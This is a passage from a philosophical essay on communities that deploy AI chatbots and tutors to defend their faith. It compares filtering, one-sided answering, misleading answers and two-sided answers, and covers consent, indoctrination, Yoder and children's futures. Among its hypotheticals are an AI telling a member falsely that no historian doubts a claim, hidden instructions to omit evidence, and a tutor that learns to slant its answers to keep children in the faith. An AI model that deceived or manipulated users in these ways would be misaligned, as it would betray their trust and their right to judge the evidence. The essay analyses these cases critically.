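The wrong may be greater when the member trusts the source. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan distinguishes between treating manipulation as a violation of autonomy and treating it as a violation of trust, and she considers the two approaches compatible. A member misled by an unknown company's chatbot ends up with less accurate beliefs, but if the chatbot is her own church's, people she relied on have also let her down.

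### Advocates in courts and pulpits

Defenders of one-sided answering can point out that societies often accept one-sided speakers. A defence lawyer doesn't list the reasons to convict her client, and nobody expects a priest to end his sermon with the case for atheism. Breakey agrees that such roles can make omissions innocent. Politicians and salespeople have a known duty to persuade, and courts tell jurors that the rules keep some kinds of evidence from them.

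Unlike most communities, a courtroom also has a lawyer for the other side and a judge who belongs to neither, and American prosecutors must hand over evidence that favours the defence. Mill wrote that few people can judge well between two sides when only one has an advocate. A chatbot that argues for the faith is roughly like a lawyer in a trial when members can easily read critics online, but if the community filters those critics out, the other side has no advocate.

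The comparison with sermons fails for a different reason. A sermon goes out to everyone at once, at an hour when people expect preaching, whereas a private conversation at midnight feels more like talking to a friend or a doctor. Breakey discusses a man who expects his best friend, a car salesman, to let friendship outweigh the sales pitch, and warns that manipulation becomes possible when two people have different ideas of what kind of conversation they are having. A chatbot that remembers the names of a member's children and asks how she slept invites her to treat it as a friend. The notice she accepted when she installed the app may not correct that impression, since some people did not correctly recall even Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's much more prominent notice.

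### Choosing an AI that defends one's faith

Some members would knowingly choose a one-sided answerer. Shlegeris's devout Christian, for example, drops an AI that finds her faith unfounded and looks for one that shares it. Breakey's account gives her choice some support, because he counts decisions about what to learn, and with whom, as an important part of running one's own life. Telling her she must use a neutral AI for her own good is also paternalistic.

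She may do more than choose a companion. Suppose she notices that her doubts come late at night, when she is exhausted, and that in the morning she regrets what she wrote to her family. She tells the AI to defend her faith from now on, even if she later asks it to stop. Philosophers call this self-binding. The usual example is Ulysses, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

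Ulysses is easy to defend. He knew what he was going to hear, he had reason to expect that it would overpower his judgement, and the ropes came off once the ship had passed. The member's instruction fits this pattern when it carries her through a bad night. It fits badly if she reads a document in June that she had never heard of when she gave the instruction in January. Her doubt is then a response to evidence, and the AI would be treating it as a symptom. (Ulysses also had his crew plug their ears with wax. Leaders who study the critics themselves and filter the internet for everyone else are binding other people, which needs a different defence.)

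Her consent could lapse if new evidence appears that she would have considered relevant when she agreed, or if she calmly and explicitly asks for the other side. It could also lapse if the community changes the AI's instructions without telling her, because she never agreed to the new ones. And her consent counted for little from the start if she would have lost her job or her marriage by refusing the app.

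In Kadous and colleagues' test of religious advice, the judges marked a model down if it set religion aside at the user's request. That would be fair if the users had asked the model in advance to refuse such requests, but they had only described themselves as believers who wanted to live by their faith. A later request is usually better evidence of what someone wants now than an earlier description.

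A community could respect both the instruction and the later request by using a delay. If she asked for the critics' case at midnight, the AI might say that it will give her the full case in 48 hours, and then do so. A setting that she could never undo would be much harder to justify. Mill argues later in *On Liberty* that people can't validly sell themselves into slavery, because they would be giving up the freedom that is the reason for respecting their choices. A chatbot that she can switch off is far from slavery, but the argument suggests that a promise to oneself needs a way out.

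### One question under four treatments

In an invented community, members believe that the founder wrote the whole of the founding text. A neighbour's letter says that she spent years writing it, and the oldest copies carry her name. But the last two chapters describe a flood that happened after her death, and most outside historians think that her followers added them. A member asks who wrote the text. The community could treat her question in four ways:

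- **Blocked:** A filter stops the historians' pages, and nobody answers her.
- **One-sided and true:** The AI tells her about the letter and the copies, and leaves out the flood.
- **Misleading:** The AI also tells her that no serious historian doubts the founder's authorship.
- **Both sides:** The AI describes the letter, the copies and the flood, and links to a historian's essay. It explains that the community believes the founder foresaw the flood, marks this as the community's view, and admits that historians have no independent evidence for it.

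| Treatment | Accuracy | Disclosure | Access to opponents | Willingness to concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Blocked** | Nothing false, but no answer | Depends on whether she can see the filter | None | None |
| **One-sided and true** | Every sentence true, overall impression doubtful | Depends on whether the AI admits that it takes a side | Open, unless there is also a filter | None unless she brings up the flood herself |
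| **Misleading** | False on a central point | None, since admitting the aim would spoil it | Open, but she has little reason to look | None |
| **Both sides** | True and fairly complete | Full | Open, with a link | Admits the weak point |

The table omits freedom to leave because the treatments don't determine it. That freedom depends on what would happen to her marriage, work and friendships if she left after concluding that the followers wrote those chapters. The misleading answer does affect it indirectly, since she can't decide to leave over a fact that the AI has hidden from her.

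How much a one-sided answer should persuade a member depends on whether the AI discloses that it is one-sided. Suppose historians have made ten independent findings about the text. If the founder wrote all of it, each finding had a 70% chance of supporting her authorship, and if she didn't, each had a 40% chance. The member starts out undecided, at 50%, and the AI tells her about three findings that support the founder. If she takes these for a fair sample, her confidence should rise to 84%. But an AI that looks only for supporting findings would almost always find at least three if the founder wrote the text (99.8%), and usually would if she didn't (83%). If the member knows that the AI works this way, her confidence should rise only to about 55%.

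She reads the same sentences in both cases, so almost 30 points of her confidence come from not knowing how the AI chose them. Disclosing the selection would remove that error in a perfect reasoner, but real people may discount the answer too little or too much, so a notice doesn't make a selective answer equivalent to a complete one.

The ranking is fairly clear when sources are open, the label is honest and people can leave the community without much loss. An answer that gives both sides respects the member's autonomy most, followed by a true but one-sided answer, then blocking. The misleading answer probably comes last, because the false claim about historians makes her think she knows the answer, while a visible filter at least leaves her aware that she doesn't.

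Other conditions change this order. An adult who enters a monastery may agree to read no newspapers for a year, knowing what she is giving up and free to leave at any time. This blocking respects her autonomy more than a secretly partisan "study helper" would, even if the helper told her nothing false. A one-sided AI also ranks lower when combined with a filter, perhaps below a filter alone, because its answers make a user less likely to notice what is missing.

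Even a full answer loses much of its value if the member can't act on it. Breakey cites Joseph Raz's view that autonomous people determine the course of their own lives. A member who may read every historian, but would never see her children again if she agreed with one of those historians, has less control over her life than a member who gets one-sided answers but can leave the community on good terms.

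The misleading answer can also leave her better informed than blocking does. If sources are open, she could disprove the AI's claim about historians in a minute, while a filter that nobody can get around would have kept her ignorant for years. She would know more, but the community would still have lied to her. How much a method wrongs someone is a separate question from how much she ends up knowing, and leaders who defend a method by its results address only the second.

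### Where philosophers would still disagree

Suppose a community meets all five conditions. Its AI is accurate, discloses which side it takes, links to the critics and includes weak points in its answers, and members can leave without losing their families. Philosophers would still disagree about whether this is enough to respect members' autonomy.

Someone who holds Scanlon's early view would probably say that one-sided answering respects autonomy more than blocking, because the link stays open and the member remains the judge of what to read and believe. For Mill, much depends on whether she clicks the link. Chen and Yang found that most students with free access to foreign news ignored it, and a member who gets a pleasant answer within seconds has even less reason to look elsewhere. If she doesn't look, she has chosen to know the historians only through her own teachers. Whether that choice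 exercises or neglects her autonomy depends on whether autonomy means freedom from interference or the active use of one's judgement, which no experiment can decide.

The AI's greater skill in argument also raises a question about autonomy. AI models have already out-argued elite debaters, and most members would do far worse than the debaters did. Breakey quotes the philosopher George Tsai, who thinks that in some decisions it matters both that the choice is right and that it is one's own. A member might lose every exchange with a completely honest AI and give in without being convinced. Arguing with an AI differs from the arguments she has always had with more skilled people, such as her pastor, because he gets tired and she has days to think before she sees him again.

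Others would ask why autonomy should be the standard at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some liberals think a state shouldn't promote autonomy as an ideal for the whole of life, because citizens reasonably disagree about how to live. A monk who has vowed obedience may think that trusting his tradition is wiser than judging each question alone, and an AI that keeps inviting him to weigh both sides would be promoting a way of life he has rejected. This is a good reason for a government not to impose two-sided answers on every religious community. But it doesn't entitle the community's leaders to deceive him, because he didn't agree to be lied to when he vowed to obey them.

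Mill considered suppressing facts or misrepresenting the other side one of the gravest offences in argument, but he didn't want the law to police it. He thought people do it in good faith so often that outsiders can rarely be confident it is culpable. A company that writes a hidden instruction telling its AI never to mention the flood leaves better evidence of intent than a Victorian preacher did. That weakens Mill's reason for leaving the matter to public opinion, at least where the company has also told its users that the AI is neutral.

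## Children and others who did not choose the community

An adult who asks an AI to defend her faith already has some idea of what a good answer looks like, because she has argued with friends and caught people in lies. A child who has talked to the community's AI tutor since she was six has learned what counts as a good answer largely from that tutor.

Suppose an AI tutor has taught a girl in the community to accept a historical claim if the elders confirm it, and to doubt anyone who has left. At 18 she wonders whether the tutor was honest, so she checks 50 of its answers with the elders, who confirm them all. She has been careful and sincerely approves of her upbringing, but a dishonest tutor would have passed the same check. Her consent at 18 therefore can't justify the tutor the way an adult's choice can.

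The same difficulty affects people born under a government that censors. They didn't choose that government, and it may also run the schools that taught them how to judge a news report.

Some parents already see chatbots as competitors in answering their children's religious questions. *Culturally Situated AI Safety for Youth* (2026), a study of Saudi young people, parents and teachers, quotes a parent who lets the children search Google about religious matters but not ask ChatGPT. Parents observed that a search returns so many sources that a confused child may come to them for help. A chatbot gives the child a single answer fitted to her question, so she has less reason to ask anyone else. A tutor built by the community would not contradict what her parents teach, but she might still stop asking them.

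### The open future

In his 1980 essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future", the American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have some rights they can't use yet. He called them "autonomy rights in escrow" (quoted in the 2001 paper *Child's Right to an Open Future*), which adults hold in trust until the child grows up. A baby can't walk, but anyone who cut off her legs would violate her future right to walk. In the same way, adults can violate a child's future right to choose her religion years before she is old enough to use it.

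Schinkel (2010), in *Compulsory Autonomy-Promoting Education*, quotes Feinberg's view that the state can't select the best influences for a child, but can insist "that all public influences be kept open" and that schools acquaint her with many accounts and evaluations of how people live. A filter fails this test. An AI tutor that leaves the internet open does better, but if it presents every other way of life together with reasons to reject it, the child gets many accounts of how people live but only one evaluation of them.

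No upbringing can keep every future open. A child who practises the violin for four hours a day will probably not become a gymnast, and a child from a secular home can't become an adult who has prayed since she was three. Critics conclude that the right to an open future doesn't determine which options matter, so parents need other moral considerations to decide. Feinberg thought parents should be guided by the child's natural tendencies, so if a girl in a young-Earth community loves fossils, her parents should be slower to close off geology than accountancy. Daily conversations with an AI tutor would reveal this interest early, and the community could use that information either to feed her curiosity or to steer her away.

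### Ethical servility

In *Creating Citizens* (1997), Eamonn Callan asks how a liberal democracy can pass on its ideals and still make room for people whose beliefs sometimes threaten those ideals. He thinks parents may not make a child ethically servile. This means shaping her so that even as an adult she can't seriously consider any way of life except theirs, typically because she knows little about the others and despises them. A woman who has considered other religions and stayed in her parents' church is not servile in this sense.

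In *The Great Sphere*, a paper from the same year, Callan treats parents' rights as no less important than their children's. He asks whether those rights let parents veto lessons about ethical diversity that conflict with their wish to instil "unswerving identification" with one way of life. To counter servility, he argues that schools should at some stage have children engage sympathetically as well as critically with beliefs their families reject.

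A filter keeps a child ignorant of other ways of life without necessarily making her despise them. A tutor can teach her about them while making her despise them. She might be able to list what Hindus believe, with five objections to each belief, without ever having wondered what it would be like to be a Hindu. The tutor has then remedied her ignorance but left out the sympathetic part of what Callan asks for.

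### Is it indoctrination?

People often accuse a school of indoctrination simply because they dislike what it teaches. Blog of the APA's *The Limits of Indoctrination Talk* (2026) describes philosophers' search for criteria that would separate fair accusations from partisan ones. Lang's *The Great Indoctrination Re-construction Project* (2007) reports that people used "indoctrination" and "education" as synonyms until the early twentieth century. In 1937 a Catholic educator could still write that he made no apology for indoctrinating his students. Lang argues that the modern, pejorative meaning grew out of the liberal ideal of the rationally autonomous individual, so a community that rejects this ideal has some reason to think the charge assumes what it should prove.

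Philosophers have defined indoctrination by the content, method, intention or result of teaching. Ranalli (2022), in *Indoctrination*, describes a content-based theory in which teaching people to believe an ideology is always indoctrination. By that standard, a censorship filter doesn't indoctrinate, because it teaches nothing, while a religious or political AI tutor does, however fairly it teaches. But ordinary lessons on why democracy is just would also count. Restricting the definition to false ideologies doesn't help much, since reasonable people disagree about which ones are false.

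Method-based theories identify indoctrination by teaching methods that bypass the pupil's reason. Lang quotes one list of such methods, which includes hiding relevant evidence and ignoring critical questions. A filter hides evidence, but a tutor that replies to every doubt ignores no questions, so these theories might not count its teaching as indoctrination. Ranalli objects to them with almost exactly this case. Pupils who learn arguments for God's existence along with rebuttals to the usual challenges can reason about their belief, but many people would still say they had been indoctrinated. He cites Callan and Arena, who point out that flagrant indoctrinators often teach standard arguments against heresies.

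Under Ivan Snook's well-known definition, which Lang quotes, a teacher indoctrinates if he intends his pupils to believe something "regardless of the evidence". An AI may have no intentions, but leaders who instruct it to defend one position whatever the evidence come very close to Snook's wording. Leaders who install a filter for the same purpose fit it too, if a filter counts as teaching. Carreon (2023), in *A method-based corruptionist account of indoctrination*, avoids the question of whether an AI has intentions by defining indoctrination as a corrupting teaching practice, whatever anyone intends. This would cover an AI tutor that learned to slant its answers because slanted answers kept more children in the faith, even if nobody had asked for that.

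Ranalli describes a theory on which teaching is indoctrination if it makes people dogmatically dismiss relevant challenges to their beliefs. He thinks some dogmatism is harmless, such as a schoolchild's refusal to take a flat Earth seriously. A filter may leave a child with no challenges to dismiss, so nobody can tell how dogmatic she is until she meets one. Thomas Green, whom Lang quotes, wrote that indoctrination succeeds only when people "use reason as a weapon under the illusion that they are seriously inquiring." An AI tutor could produce that illusion very well, but a filter is poorly suited to it because a child who has never discussed her belief has little reason to think she has investigated it.

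Only the theories based on method give the tutor much credit for answering questions, and the case of the well-rehearsed pupil is a standard objection to them. But Green accepted that adults must sometimes teach first and give reasons later, as when they warn a small child about a hot stove. A tutor could do this by giving a six-year-old simple answers, then reviewing them with her at 14 and showing her what the critics say about each.

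### The case for passing on a way of life

Parents want their children to share their language, calendar, songs and way of treating neighbours, as well as certain opinions, and a community that can't pass on this way of life will disappear. Religious minorities have often had to defend this interest against governments. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court heard the case of three Amish parents who had kept children of 14 and 15 out of school after the eighth grade. State law required attendance until 16, and a county court had fined each parent $5.

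The parents said that high school taught competition and worldly success and took children away from the community just when they should be learning farm work and preparing for adult baptism. John Hostetler, a scholar of Amish life, testified that compulsory high school would eventually destroy the Old Order community. The Court sided with the parents. Wisconsin had argued that children who later left would be unprepared for life outside, but the Court called this speculative, because employers would welcome Amish skills and work habits.

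The Court also argued that forcing Amish children through two more years of school would not be neutral, because the state would then "in large measure influence, if not determine, the religious future of the child". Civitas' *Family and state in education* also sides with parents. It cites the UN's declaration of human rights, which gives parents a prior right to choose their children's education, but adds that children don't belong to their parents as a car does. Robinson (2017) defends the position stated in his title, *Liberal-Democratic States Should Privilege Parental Efforts to Instill Identities and Values*. *Liberalism and Parental Control of Education* (2009) objects that theorists such as Callan break with Locke and Mill when they let the state override parents. Mill feared that a general state education would mould people to be exactly alike.

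Schinkel reviewed the liberal arguments for making every school promote autonomy and found none that succeeds. Some depend on evidence that nobody has, and others on too demanding an idea of autonomy. This is a good reason to be wary of compulsion, but parents may be wrong to do something even if a government has no right to forbid it. No child gets a neutral starting point, but some starting points are much harder to leave than others. A secular family could also make its children servile by teaching them to despise believers.

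The judgment in *Yoder* was also narrow. The children had already had eight years of school, and the Court said that few other religious groups could have made such a strong case. Justice Byron White, who agreed with the result, said it would have been "a very different case" if the Amish had rejected all schooling. He said that some Amish children might want to become ballet dancers or nuclear physicists, and that the state has a legitimate interest in giving them an option other than the life they know.

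In 1972, more schooling meant both more skills and more contact with outsiders. In Shlegeris's scenario, an AI tutor can provide the skills without the contact, for example by teaching university calculus to a child who never meets an unbeliever. A community that used such a tutor could answer the objection that its children lack skills. A court would then have to decide whether contact with other ways of life matters for its own sake.

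### Asking the child

Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because the Court had weighed the interests of the parents and the state but not those of the children. He agreed with the result for Jonas Yoder, whose daughter Frieda, aged 15, had testified that attending high school went against her own religious beliefs. Nobody had asked the other two children for their views. Douglas wanted new hearings for them, and pointed out that consulting every school-age Amish child in Wisconsin would not be hard, since there were only 256. The majority replied that the children were not parties to the case and that nothing suggested they disagreed with their parents.

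Douglas's proposal would protect a child who already wants something else, but it would do less for one who has never imagined wanting it. Frieda's testimony, which settled the matter for her, included two one-word answers confirming that religion was her only reason for leaving school. A girl who had spent ten years with a tutor could spend an hour fluently explaining her reasons to the judge. He would learn that she agreed with her parents, but not whether she had ever been in a position to disagree, and the better the tutor had done its job, the less he would learn from her hearing.

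### Homeroom

Some families already use AI to pass on their values. The University of Notre Dame's *Researcher shows how AI can personalize learning for homeschooling families* describes Homeroom, a platform built on a large language model. Researchers tested it with Muslim families in the Toronto area from April to July 2025. Parents used it to write stories for their children's ethics lessons and to plan curricula around their family's heritage. One participant said she would use it mainly because such stories are hard to find in libraries and expensive to buy.

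The parents wanted to preview and edit everything before their children saw it. One asked for stories about humility and wanted them to show everyday practices her children knew, such as sitting on the floor to eat, but got moralising narration. Homeroom included features that showed children material from outside their own background. Mohammad Rashidujjaman Rifat, one of its designers, cites these features in reply to critics who say such tools build echo chambers. The strength of that reply would depend largely on whether parents leave the outside material in when they edit.

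The researchers evaluated Homeroom's usability and how well it served parents. The reported findings don't cover what the children came to believe, what they knew about other religions or how they would respond to an objection. Homeroom helps parents prepare lessons, whereas a tutor would answer a child's doubts directly. *Who Guides Whom?* (2026), a study of Bangladeshi Muslim families, describes something closer to supervising a tutor. One woman, worried that people can become emotionally dependent on AI, tried to configure how it would behave instead of banning it.

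### What leaving requires

A right to leave is worth little to someone who can't use it. To use it, a person needs to know that other ways of life exist, have skills that earn a living, know someone outside who would help, and be able to imagine herself living outside the community. The table shows how a filter and a one-sided tutor would probably affect each of these conditions.

| What she needs | Filter, no tutor | Tutor, outside open |
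|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge of alternatives** | Mostly missing | Present, but with a refutation attached |
| **Skills** | Depends on her school | Could be excellent |
| **Contacts outside** | None online | Possible, unless the tutor teaches her to distrust outsiders |
| **Ability to imagine leaving** | May never develop | May develop, but as a story that ends badly |

A tutor leaves her more of the things she needs than a filter does, but it can damage the last two of those things in ways that are hard to see. How much she would have to give up to leave is a separate question, as it is for adults. Someone who rejects her government's official beliefs may have to emigrate to escape its filter, while an Amish teenager can walk to the next farm.

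### A child with an answer to everything

If McGuire's results apply here, a child who has rehearsed replies to every objection is less likely to leave than one who has heard none, at least after both have met a critic. But the sheltered child isn't necessarily better prepared to decide for herself whether to leave. Suppose she takes a job at 19 and a colleague raises an objection she can't answer. Because she has no practice in weighing one view against another, she may lose her faith within a month and adopt whatever the colleague believes. Leaving may then be no more her own decision than staying was.

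The rehearsed girl knows that other people disagree and roughly why. If one of the tutor's replies starts to look weak when she is 30, she can go back to the objection it was meant to answer. Hans Mattsson had some of this advantage because as a boy he took his questions to people who believed something else. The conviction he formed didn't stop him from changing his mind decades later.

Rehearsing objections in this way makes a child better able to leave the community than silence does. But it could make her less able to leave if the replies teach her a lasting distrust of critics, or if the tutor always wins and she never learns what it is like to be persuaded by a good argument.

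Researchers could test which kind of rehearsal a child has had by swapping names, as Liu and colleagues did when they changed only the cities in their requests to chatbots. They could show teenagers an argument that their religion's founder worked a miracle, and later show them the same argument about the founder of another religion. If a girl finds the two about equally convincing, she has a standard that she could one day apply to her own community. If she rates the first at nine out of ten and the second at two, and can't name a difference between the arguments, her tutor has probably taught her conclusions more than reasoning. Most people favour their own side somewhat, so the researchers would need to compare these teenagers with others whose families had never used such a tutor.
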